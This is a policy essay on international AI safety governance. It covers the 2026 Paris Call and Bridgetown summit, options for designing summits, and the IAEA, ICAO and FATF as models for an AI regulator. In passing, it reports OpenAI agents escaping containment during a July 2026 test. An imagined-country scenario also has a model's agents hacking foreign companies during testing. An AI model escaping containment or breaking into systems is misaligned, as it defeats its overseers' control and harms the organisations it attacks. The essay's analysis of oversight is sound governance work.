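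Even the list of signatories is uncertain. A Canadian government statement, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch version of 10 November lists nine states and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the developer Sakana AI. The three added states had all taken part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may include them only because they attended, or they may have signed slightly later.

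The Call remained open, and more governments joined. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 17 states and 10 developers had joined (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). At the summit, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). On these figures, the number of states tripled in two weeks, while the number of companies rose by one.

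The most important governments and companies that did not sign on the first day were the United States, China, Google and Meta, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussion. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how much the Call can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI. The lack of an American government signature matters less for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which signed for themselves, than for Google and Meta, which have made no such promise.

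Countries at the meeting also disagreed about how similar their rules should be. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted closer technical cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could monitor models differently, according to Libnanews. Governments can accept a common format for test results without agreeing on what to do when a model fails, which may explain why the Call is much more specific about evaluation than about enforcement.

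### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks later, the United Nations and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, were particularly concerned about countries that use AI but have little ability to test it or respond when it goes wrong. According to World Bank figures from 2026 that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

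WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes the summit's four practical aims: a shared understanding of new risks, common terms and comparable assessments, lessons from serious incidents, and better testing in local conditions. Local testing matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language its developer has hardly tested.

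The organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online. They included ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, the heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were due to attend. The agenda excluded military uses. One roundtable covered access and linguistic diversity, because many developing countries worry as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the summit that AI was in some ways outpacing safety but also needed to spread faster in the global South.

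Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at the meeting. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as asking governments to develop one within a year, with "independent and credible oversight". Speaking to reporters at the end of the summit, he more cautiously called on governments to begin discussions. Gill explained that the framework would give countries a structure on which to build their own systems for assessing and managing risks, and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

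The proposal does not explain how the oversight would work. If each country adapts the framework as it likes, an independent body could compare national systems and publish its findings, but it would have no common rule to enforce. Comparison could still be useful, especially for a government starting from nothing, but it would not give that government power over a developer in California or Beijing.

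The Bridgetown meeting produced no negotiated agreement because the organisers had not planned one. They wanted pledges and calls to action, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes that they were not seeking a treaty or binding rules. A mixed gathering of ministers, diplomats, scientists and executives would also have been poorly suited to negotiation. Even the weak communiqués of the Nuclear Security Summits required long preparation by sherpas.

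By not seeking agreement on a text, the UN avoided both a diluted text and a public refusal like the one in Paris in 2025. However, the call from Bridgetown commits nobody except perhaps Secretary-General Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026. He said he would recommend the subject to his successor, on whom the proposal's first year will largely depend.

### The design options

The Oxford memo by Velasco and her colleagues is still a useful guide to how a summit could work, although it predates the refusals in Paris and the incidents of 2026. Its recommendations were for the existing series, but a security summit would face the same choices, with less reason to include every subject a host might want to add.

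| Choice | Main options | Oxford recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; competitive bids; turns by region; joint hosts | Regions take turns, with bids from countries within each region |
| Secretariat | Host's own staff; small continuing team; permanent independent office | Small continuing team alongside the host's staff |
| Participants | Host decides; fixed criteria; core group plus guests; all countries | Core group for governance, wider group for public benefits |
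| Agenda | Host decides; parallel working groups; three successive hosts plan together; steering committee | Multi-year plan under a steering committee, with hosts cooperating |
| Frequency | Annual, with continuing contacts; roughly every six months; annual, with interim meetings | Annual, with interim technical and ministerial meetings |
| Scope | Advanced AI only; its risks and opportunities; AI in general | Two tracks, with advanced AI as the main one |

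### Host and secretariat

A bidding system would select a country that wants the job and can afford it. Velasco and colleagues would choose the host two years ahead to allow time to prepare, and would have the past, present and future hosts work together. They also favour neutral venues, so that the main AI powers will come. Geneva is one such venue.

The record of past summits supports joint hosting more strongly than their recommendation does. Britain helped to organise the Seoul summit, which kept Bletchley's guests, format and main subject. India helped to organise the Paris summit, and its own summit in New Delhi continued the broader programme. These two examples suggest, though only weakly, that a co-host preserves whatever agenda it inherits, wide or narrow. Organisers should therefore settle a security summit's subject before choosing its two hosts. The main drawback of joint hosting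 is that the two governments may disagree and delay the preparations.

Neither the nuclear summits nor the AI summits had a large permanent secretariat. The host's officials can respond quickly, but they change jobs, and their successors may not know what earlier participants promised. An independent office would keep a record of those promises, but it would need funding, and participants would argue at length about where to put it. The OECD, for instance, has relevant experience, but China is not a member.

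A small continuing team seems the right compromise, mainly because somebody has to keep track of the pledges. Its most useful product would be a public list of each pledge, its deadline, and the evidence that it has been fulfilled. An outside tracker did this work for the Seoul commitments. The conflicting lists of signatories to the Paris Call show that someone needs to be responsible for even a basic record. The team would not need the power to punish, and governments would probably resist granting it.

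### Participants and the two tracks

A host that chooses which countries to invite can act quickly but may appear to favour its friends. Fixed criteria are more predictable and let excluded countries see how they might qualify. Universal participation is easiest to defend as fair but hardest to manage. A core group with invited guests is a compromise, but the guests may resent their lower status.

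Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing participants by criteria such as AI capabilities, expertise, regulation and authority over frontier developers. Their possible core group of 15 countries and the European Union includes the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It includes no country from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed at Bletchley. It also omits Bahrain, Finland and Norway, three of the Paris Call's first six states. Criteria based on capability would thus have excluded some of the governments most willing to act.

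Keeping a meeting small does not guarantee a strong text or the participation of the United States and China. Six states signed the first version of the Paris Call, fewer than at any of the summits, yet the text was cautious and neither country signed it. Bletchley had nearly 30 participants, including both. A security summit needs the governments with authority over frontier developers. It should also include some governments that have suffered or investigated serious incidents, such as Australia, whether or not they have a leading developer.

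The summit also needs a rule about who represents each country. Some countries have sent leaders to AI summits while others sent officials, which Velasco and colleagues think can create tension and suggest uneven commitment. The G20 is clearer about who should attend. A host could reserve the closing session for leaders who bring a pledge, which would also recreate some of the pressure of the nuclear summits.

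The role of companies is harder to decide. The memo recommends adding the leading AI companies to the core track but also suggests they might only be observers. At Seoul, companies made promises about their own conduct in a separate document, and governments negotiated their statement among themselves. The Paris Call combined company and government commitments in one document, so some paragraphs bind everyone in general and it is difficult to tell which signatory has to create the repository. Separate pledges, as at Seoul, are workable and would make it clearer who is responsible for what.

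The Oxford proposal for two tracks would keep the governance of advanced AI in the core group and leave the public benefits to a larger meeting whose agenda the host sets. Only the core track would normally produce a political declaration. If France had done this in 2025, Britain might have been able to sign a security text without signing a broader one. It is less clear that the United States would have signed either text, given Vance's objections to regulation.

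Many governments would dislike being put in the second track. A cyberattack or an unsafe model could harm them even though they had no say in the rules, and a separate meeting on benefits could look like a poor substitute. Organisers could reduce this problem by opening individual security pledges, like the nuclear summits' gift baskets, to countries outside the core group. A government not invited to negotiate the main text could then still join an arrangement for sharing incident reports.

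### Agenda and frequency

Letting the host set the agenda gives it a reason to invest in the summit, but it also led a series about extreme risks to include culture and the energy market. Parallel working groups bring in more expertise but can become poorly coordinated. If three successive hosts plan together, as countries holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union do over 18 months, they can continue work from one summit to the next, but they may be slower to respond to something new.

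The record supports a short, permanent mandate that hosts cannot change, since the nuclear summits benefited from keeping to one subject. A security summit could cover only misuse, theft and loss of control, and leave copyright, employment and investment to the main AI summits. A steering committee could choose each year's priorities within those limits, and containment during tests would be an obvious one after 2026.

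Annual summits with interim meetings would suit this work. The nuclear summits could be held every two years because uranium changes slowly. The original six-month interval between AI summits left governments little time to carry out their promises before preparing new ones. Velasco and colleagues warned that overly frequent meetings might become repetitive and lack substance. In the year of the Hugging Face attack, New Delhi had already hosted the annual summit when the problem arose, and gatherings in Paris and Bridgetown served as improvised interim meetings. A planned interim meeting would have had staff, a guest list and earlier pledges to examine.

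### Whether a separate summit is worth holding

One objection to a security summit is that there are already too many meetings. Between June and November 2026, leaders, ministers or diplomats discussed the risks of AI at the G7 in Évian, the UN Security Council, the online meeting that Singapore's prime minister addressed, and the meetings in Paris and Bridgetown. Britain also plans to make AI prominent in its G20 presidency in 2027. Each event takes time from the few officials who understand the subject and gives governments another chance to announce concern instead of passing a law.

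Some of this is for show, since a summit gives its host good publicity and a large investment announcement is easier to celebrate than a rule that may delay a product. Companies benefit too, because they can appear responsible by signing a text with no deadline. Sceptics can also point to Seoul, where companies did accept a deadline and most failed to meet it in full. On this view, governments would do better to work on legislation such as California's, which turned a voluntary promise into a duty without another meeting.

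But summits can support legislation. California's lawmakers could draw on an idea that companies had already accepted in public, and European officials used the Seoul commitments in a similar way. Summits can also bring together governments that would not join the same treaty, as when China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. The meetings of 2026 have weakened that claim, though none of them combines a regular schedule, a fixed membership and a way to follow up on pledges.

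The main argument for a separate summit is therefore that it would set deadlines. Governments could get much of the benefit more cheaply by adding a security day to the Geneva summit, with its own guest list and agenda, and making it the deadline for parts of the Paris Call. By then the signatories could reasonably have agreed on a format for evaluation results, opened the repository and settled how to classify serious incidents. None of this requires a treaty, and outsiders could easily tell whether it had happened. If the signatories could not meet that deadline, a new series of summits would be unlikely to achieve more.

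Holding the summit in Geneva would not overcome the reluctance of the United States, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, refused to sign in Paris in 2025, and joined the discussion there in November 2026 without joining the declaration. A security summit can make useful progress on testing and incident reports without an American signature, because American companies can make their own pledges. Its participants cannot promise limits on what those companies develop unless the companies agree or the US government requires it.

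## Treaty agencies as models: nuclear energy and civil aviation

No summit has had its own inspectors, but two agencies founded by treaty check whether governments keep their promises. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, audits the authorities that supervise airlines. Many designs for an international AI regulator draw on one or the other. The choice matters because the IAEA measures the dangerous material itself, whereas ICAO checks whether a government is supervising its industry properly.

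### The IAEA's two jobs

The IAEA separates its safety work, which aims to prevent accidents, from its safeguards, which are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often confuse the two.

The safety standards are advisory. According to the IAEA, governments can choose whether to adopt them in their own regulations. The standards bind only the agency itself and the projects it assists, so a country that accepts help with a reactor must agree to apply them there. Committees of experts and officials from member countries prepare the standards, and the agency's 35-country Board of Governors approves the most important ones.

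The IAEA's safety standards can still be influential as advice. Britain's nuclear regulator has used them as a benchmark for its own safety principles, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. In 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the first legally binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations, which the IAEA's *International Legal Framework for Nuclear Safety* calls the cornerstone of the system. But the treaty relies on governments reviewing one another's reports and gives the agency no power to inspect a reactor for safety.

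Safeguards, by contrast, are binding. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. The five nuclear-armed members accept inspections only at civil sites they choose to offer.

Even careful writers confuse safeguards with safety. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares common methods for testing AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", although safeguards do not assess safety. The difference would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test that the company itself was running. That was more like a reactor accident than the secret diversion of uranium, which safeguards are meant to detect. An AI agency with the same powers as the IAEA could only have advised OpenAI on containment.

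### From a declaration to the Security Council

A safeguards case starts with a declaration. The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how each plant is designed. Plant operators then keep accounts, rather as a bank does, and at regular intervals they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If the operator measures 209.4 kg, 0.6 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors check the books, count and weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They must then judge whether the missing 0.6 kg is due to measurement error or theft.

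The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a 1 per cent measurement error would amount to 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, so inspectors can't rely on accounting alone.

Iran is an example of a country that gave unsatisfactory answers. The agency found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and Iran did not credibly explain how they got there. Iran also failed to say where some nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone, and stopped applying a rule that requires early notice of new nuclear plants, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The resolution passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, MyJoyOnline reported.

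Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the agency stopped its verification work there. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections after the Board criticised Iran again in November. A year after the first finding, the governments behind a further resolution were still complaining that Iran refused to cooperate (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

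Reporting the breach to the UN Security Council required a separate vote. The Board approved the referral later in 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The Council can impose sanctions, but Russia and China, which opposed both the finding and the referral, can veto them.

Earlier UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025 by a different route. The 2015 nuclear deal had a "snapback" procedure that restored sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto therefore could not protect Iran, although Russia and China rejected the result. Automatic penalties are also central to the most detailed AI proposal.

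The Iranian case took six years to go from the first of these failures to a formal finding, and more than a year after that to reach the Council. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than that. Although the agency's inspectors could establish that Iran's account was not credible, they had no power to make Iran let them back in.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They correctly confirmed that the declared material was present. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at sites the agency did not know about. Iraq had left this programme out of its accounts, so they still balanced. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave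 them far wider powers.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can accept in addition to their existing safeguards. A government that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, sometimes two hours, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force. Iran signed but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

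The agency also began to use information from national intelligence services. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how it persuaded governments to share secrets. Staff signed non-disclosure agreements, and few of them saw the material. Some governments briefed only the director general and a handful of others. An AI agency would need similar arrangements, because inspecting only the data centres that governments declared would repeat the mistake made in Iraq.

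### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO dates from the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governments negotiated during the Second World War so that civil flights could resume afterwards under common rules. Its standards cover matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation.

A proposal for a new standard usually comes from a government or a specialist panel. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews it, asks governments and industry bodies for comments, and revises it. The Council, a group of countries elected by the whole membership, then adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all member countries registers disapproval within a set period. The process typically takes about two years.

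A country that cannot or will not comply with an ICAO standard can opt out. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires it to notify ICAO of any difference between its own rules and the standard, within 60 days if the standard has been amended. ICAO then informs the other members. The option to opt out makes demanding standards easier to adopt, because a government that objects has less reason to block them. Notification lets other countries know where the gaps are and decide how to respond.

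An AI standards body could copy the procedure. If the standard required developers to report serious incidents within seven days, a government that preferred 30 days would have to say so publicly. Developers would then know which deadline applied in each country, and other governments could make the seven-day deadline a condition of access to their markets.

### How the audits get their force

For decades ICAO wrote standards without systematically checking whether governments applied them. The United States began its own checks in 1992. ICAO followed with voluntary audits in 1996 and made them compulsory in 1999.

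The auditors examine the government's system for supervising aviation and do not certify the airlines. They check whether the country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, a sound procedure for issuing licences and a record of getting safety problems fixed. If the authority appears unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly, ICAO can declare a "Significant Safety Concern".

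ICAO cannot close anyone's airspace. Trager and colleagues explain that other governments enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a foreign authority meets ICAO standards and can keep that country's airlines out if the authority does not. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. The European Union publishes a list of airlines it bans, and can ban every airline licensed by a particular country's authority.

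In 2015 ICAO declared a Significant Safety Concern about how Thailand's aviation authority certified airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers that year, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but Thailand did not regain its full FAA rating until 2025. The restrictions also hurt well-run Thai airlines, which gave them a strong reason to press their government for reform.

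ICAO also helps countries fix the problems its audits find. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The concern was resolved, but the European Union did not then lift the ban it had imposed on Kyrgyz airlines in 2006. Each government decides whether to give foreign airlines access to its market, and an ICAO clearance does not oblige it to lift a ban.

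The system depends heavily on the regulators of the countries that build aircraft. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after the FAA had approved a design with a dangerous flight-control system. International audits of governments had not prevented this failure by one of the world's most respected regulators. China grounded the aircraft first, and many other countries did so before the United States. The episode is a warning for AI, where a few national regulators would oversee almost all frontier developers. It also shows the value of letting other governments refuse a product.

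### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues made the fullest proposal for applying the aviation model to AI. They suggested an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulators) rather than AI companies or individual models. The IAIO would write minimum standards and check whether each jurisdiction had put them into law and could enforce them. It would assess results as well as laws, an approach the proposal takes from the Financial Action Task Force's work on money laundering.

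The proposal covers civilian AI only. One possible standard would require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

- a licence to develop and deploy a frontier model, for which the developer would submit its plans in advance and have the risks evaluated;
- a licence for the company, which would depend on its security and its past conduct;
- a licence for large data centres, which would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

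For example, the proposal set the threshold for a model at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations during training. A year later, Belfield described a threshold a hundred times higher as the emerging norm. Trager and his co-authors had expected such adjustments, but ICAO's two-year procedure would probably be too slow to keep up with them.

Enforcement would rely on trade restrictions. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other inputs to those countries. They would implement both measures through domestic law.

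Governments often agree to punish a breach and then leave it to others, because sanctions are costly to whoever imposes them. Under the proposal, a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions against others to keep its own certificate. Penalties would therefore apply automatically unless governments agreed to stop them. The snapback procedure against Iran worked in much the same way.

| System | What the agency checks | Who can impose a cost |
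|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety standards | Little, unless a country asks for a review or assistance | National regulators |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material and sites | UN Security Council; individual governments |
| ICAO | Governments' supervision of aviation | Governments that restrict foreign airlines |
| Proposed IAIO | Governments' supervision of AI | Certified countries, through trade bans |

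The proposal leaves inspection of companies to national regulators partly to protect secrets. An international inspector who learned how a leading developer trained its models might pass the knowledge to a rival country. National regulators would act as a "firewall". Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and the arrangement would suit large developers, but the concern about leaks is reasonable. The authors concede that some risk would remain, since the IAIO would need to know a good deal about frontier methods to write useful standards.

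### An imagined country gains and loses its certificate

Suppose Norvia, an imaginary country of ten million people, has one frontier developer and two large data centres. Its parliament passes the three licensing laws and bans AI imports from uncertified countries and chip exports to them. Norvia has too few specialists to examine the developer, so it asks the IAIO to do the technical monitoring, as smaller states could under the proposal. The Norvian regulator keeps the power to impose penalties.

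IAIO assessors visit the regulator. They read the laws and ask for evidence that the laws work: a list of every large training run in the country, the chip records from both data centres, and examples of applications that the regulator refused. They are satisfied, and Norvia receives its certificate. Its developer can sell in every certified country, and its data centres can buy the latest chips.

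Three years later the developer trains a much larger model without a licence. During a test, the model's agents hack into companies abroad. The regulator knows about the unlicensed training but does nothing, because the developer is the country's largest taxpayer. The IAIO gives Norvia six months to act and offers to send experts. (The proposal does not specify a grace period, but ICAO's practice suggests one.) The government still does nothing, so the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

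The other members' laws now take effect. Norvia's developer loses its main export markets. A German carmaker whose voice assistant runs on the Norvian model has to switch to another model. Chip shipments stop, as do sales by smaller Norvian software companies that had obeyed every rule. Those companies, like the Thai airlines, have good reason to lobby their own government.

The chips in Norvia's data centres will still work, though they will gradually fall behind newer ones. If the developer has published the model, anyone can still run a copy, which customs checks will not detect. The German carmaker may not know which model its supplier uses. Trager and his colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

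The threat would also be much less credible against a country that everyone else depended on. Businesses across the world use American models, so a ban on those models would hurt the governments that imposed it. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a key country could set off a series of withdrawals and leave only a weaker agreement, if any. Certification is therefore better suited to stopping developers from moving to countries with lax rules than to disciplining the countries where the leading developers are already based.

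### The case for comparing AI with nuclear energy

Belfield prefers a model closer to the nuclear one. He proposes an international agency that would monitor projects, such as training runs and data centres, and eventually inspect some of them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support the agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. Countries that did not comply with the agency's rules could not import the most advanced AI chips.

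The argument depends on the hardware that AI needs. Training a frontier model requires huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. The chips are also hard to make. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment subject to nuclear export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in the production of AI chips. All these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Stockpiling chips would not let a country escape the restrictions for long, because each generation soon becomes outdated.

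Remote checks could come before inspections. An auditor might send a coded challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A late reply would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run or was not where its owner claimed. The auditor would not see what the chip was calculating. Inspectors might then visit a data centre and examine randomly selected racks for tampering.

Belfield acknowledges that the case would weaken if developers needed much less computing power or could spread training over many small sites. He also expected the frontier to advance in big jumps every one or two years, which would leave an inspector time to examine each generation. Leading developers now release new models several times a year.

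### The case against

Critics make three main points. AI models are easy to copy, their dangers are hard to measure, and private companies build them.

Afina and Lewis (2023) stress in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that bomb materials leave unique physical traces, which inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. Software leaves no such traces. Controlling chips does not fully solve this problem, because a stolen or published model can run on far less hardware than was needed to train it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies, Sophia Hatz reports that even advocates of chip controls see no close nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model.

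Measurement is at least as serious a difficulty. The IAEA can say that about 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb anywhere, but nobody can give an equivalent figure for a dangerous AI model. The number of operations used in training is a rough substitute, but improved methods steadily reduce the number needed for a given ability, so inspectors might measure the computing perfectly and still misjudge the risk.

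Afina and Lewis also objected in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The incidents of 2026 have weakened the broader suggestion that the most serious dangers are hypothetical, though break-ins at a few organisations are far less serious than the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments founded the IAEA after seeing what a nuclear weapon could do, but they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

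Governments have less direct control over frontier AI developers than over nuclear material, so an AI treaty would depend on national laws. But governments already license private airlines and nuclear operators, so the role of private companies is more an argument for a competent national regulator than against an international agency.

A less familiar objection seems stronger. IAEA safeguards mainly constrain countries without nuclear weapons, and the great powers support the safeguards partly because they don't want more countries to acquire them. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests in AI. An AI inspectorate would need to examine the leading countries first, because they have the most capable models. The nuclear precedent offers little evidence that those countries would agree to inspection.

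Chip controls also raise the question of fairness. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Belfield thinks the most likely version of the agency he proposes would consist of American allies without China, and admits that other countries might resent a division between those allowed advanced chips and those denied them. Such an agency would exclude the main rival of the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

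Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, offers warnings from approaches that failed, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that an IAEA for AI would work. Most of the studies she reviewed that discuss the idea also emphasise its limits.

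*Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) makes a better case for copying the IAEA's organisation than for copying its inspections. It attributes the agency's success to technical expertise and a secretariat that can resist political pressure. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, went before the Security Council and contradicted claims about Iraq's weapons made by the United States, the agency's most powerful member. An AI agency would need the same independence whether it inspected chips, tested models or audited governments.

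### How long the agencies took

| | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding proposal or treaty | 1953 | 1944 |
| Agency starts work | 1957 | 1947 |
| First inspections or compulsory audits | Early 1960s | 1999 |
| Major extension | Inspection of all declared material, 1970s; Additional Protocol, 1997 | Continuous monitoring, 2010s |

The IAEA's inspectors started work about nine years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. At first they covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material came in the early 1970s. The Additional Protocol came more than 40 years after Eisenhower's speech, and only after the agency had failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. ICAO introduced compulsory audits 55 years after the Chicago Convention.

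An AI agency would not have to be as slow as these figures suggest. ICAO moved from voluntary to compulsory audits in only three years, because by then it had detailed standards and its members had regulators to audit. For most of the preceding decades, governments had been unwilling to be audited. Backovsky and Bryson add that the IAEA's slow start was useful, since the agency already had trained staff and some authority when the NPT came into force in 1970. They conclude that governments should found an AI agency early and let it grow.

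In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of the IAIO within six months of a summit. In 2026 scientists were still calling for an international institution, this time linked to the United Nations. Certifying countries would be harder than agreeing on a structure, because few have a regulator with legal powers over frontier developers. The United States still relies largely on voluntary commitments, so an auditor would have little to certify there.

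The aviation precedent suggests starting with voluntary audits. Australia, which plans a regulator, could invite foreign experts to assess it against a short standard on containment and incident reporting, and the European Union could do the same for its AI Act. The audits could begin within a year or two, and the results could be published before any trade depended on them. The audits would not restrain developers in countries that refused to take part, but they would give governments a tested standard to write into their market-access laws.

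## Financial standard-setters as models: peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, yet more than 200 countries and territories have accepted its rules against money laundering. It sends experts from some countries to assess others and publishes the names of those that do badly. Banks and investors may then avoid the listed countries. An AI body built this way could start with a few willing governments, without waiting for a treaty. But it would need someone to put pressure on the countries it lists, as banks may do for the FATF, and researchers still disagree about how much effect the banks have.

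### From 16 members to a worldwide system

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from hiding their profits in the banking system. The European Commission and eight other countries, all European except Australia, joined them. In 1990 the members issued 40 Recommendations, which ask governments, among other things, to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members extended the Recommendations to cover the financing of terrorism, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

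The Financial Action Task Force is still small. It had 39 members and a staff of 65 in Paris, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse.

At first the Recommendations had little force outside the group, because other countries had not helped to write them and had little reason to follow them. The members solved this with a network of regional bodies, of which there are now nine. A country that joins its regional body accepts the FATF's standards without becoming a member of the FATF. The rules could therefore spread almost everywhere while a few governments continued to write them.

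The members originally relied on peer pressure and rejected a blacklist. They changed their minds in 2000 and publicly named 23 countries and territories within two years. They have revised the procedure several times since.

### How an evaluation works

The FATF calls its peer review a mutual evaluation. Assessors rate a country's technical compliance, meaning its laws and institutions, from "compliant" to "non-compliant" on each of the 40 Recommendations. They also rate effectiveness, meaning results, from "high" to "low" on each of 11 intended outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers. A country with an excellent law that its prosecutors never use would do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

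*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) describes the FATF's peer-review procedure. At least six months before the visit, the FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the government. It then chooses about five assessors, including specialists in law, finance and policing, from countries that have volunteered staff. The government sends them its laws and evidence that its system works.

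The visit usually lasts ten working days. At least 27 more weeks pass before the members discuss the report. During this time outside reviewers comment on the draft, and the government can dispute its ratings at a meeting with the assessors. All the members decide the final text at their meeting, the plenary. Even without delays, the process takes more than a year.

A country with poor results normally has about another year to improve before the members decide whether to list it. They publish two lists, in February, June and October:

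- The grey list names countries under "increased monitoring". According to the FATF (2026), a country on it has promised to fix specific weaknesses by agreed dates.
- The black list names countries that have made too little progress or will not cooperate. The FATF asks governments to make their banks check dealings with these countries more strictly and, in the worst cases, to take further measures against them.

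To leave the grey list, a country must complete its action plan. The FATF then sends a team to confirm that the reforms are working and likely to last. Monaco was approaching this stage in June 2026 (Rosemont, *FATF update on the list of monitored jurisdictions*, 2026). At that month's plenary, members added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). This left 22 countries and territories on the grey list, while North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the black list (Sanction Scanner, *FATF Plenary June 2026*, 2026).

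The process can be slow. In South Africa, nearly six years passed between the assessors' visit and the country's removal from the grey list. Assessors visited in late 2019, and the FATF published their report in October 2021, after a pandemic delay. Parliament passed two reform laws in December 2022, too late to prevent a grey-listing in February 2023. The country left the list in October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025).

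### Why banks react to a list

Grey-listing puts pressure on a country through the foreign banks that handle its international payments, although it does not prohibit any transaction. A bank in a small country usually can't make dollar payments by itself, so it keeps an account with a large foreign bank, known as a correspondent. When the FATF grey-lists the country, the correspondent may ask more questions, delay payments, raise its charges or close the account.

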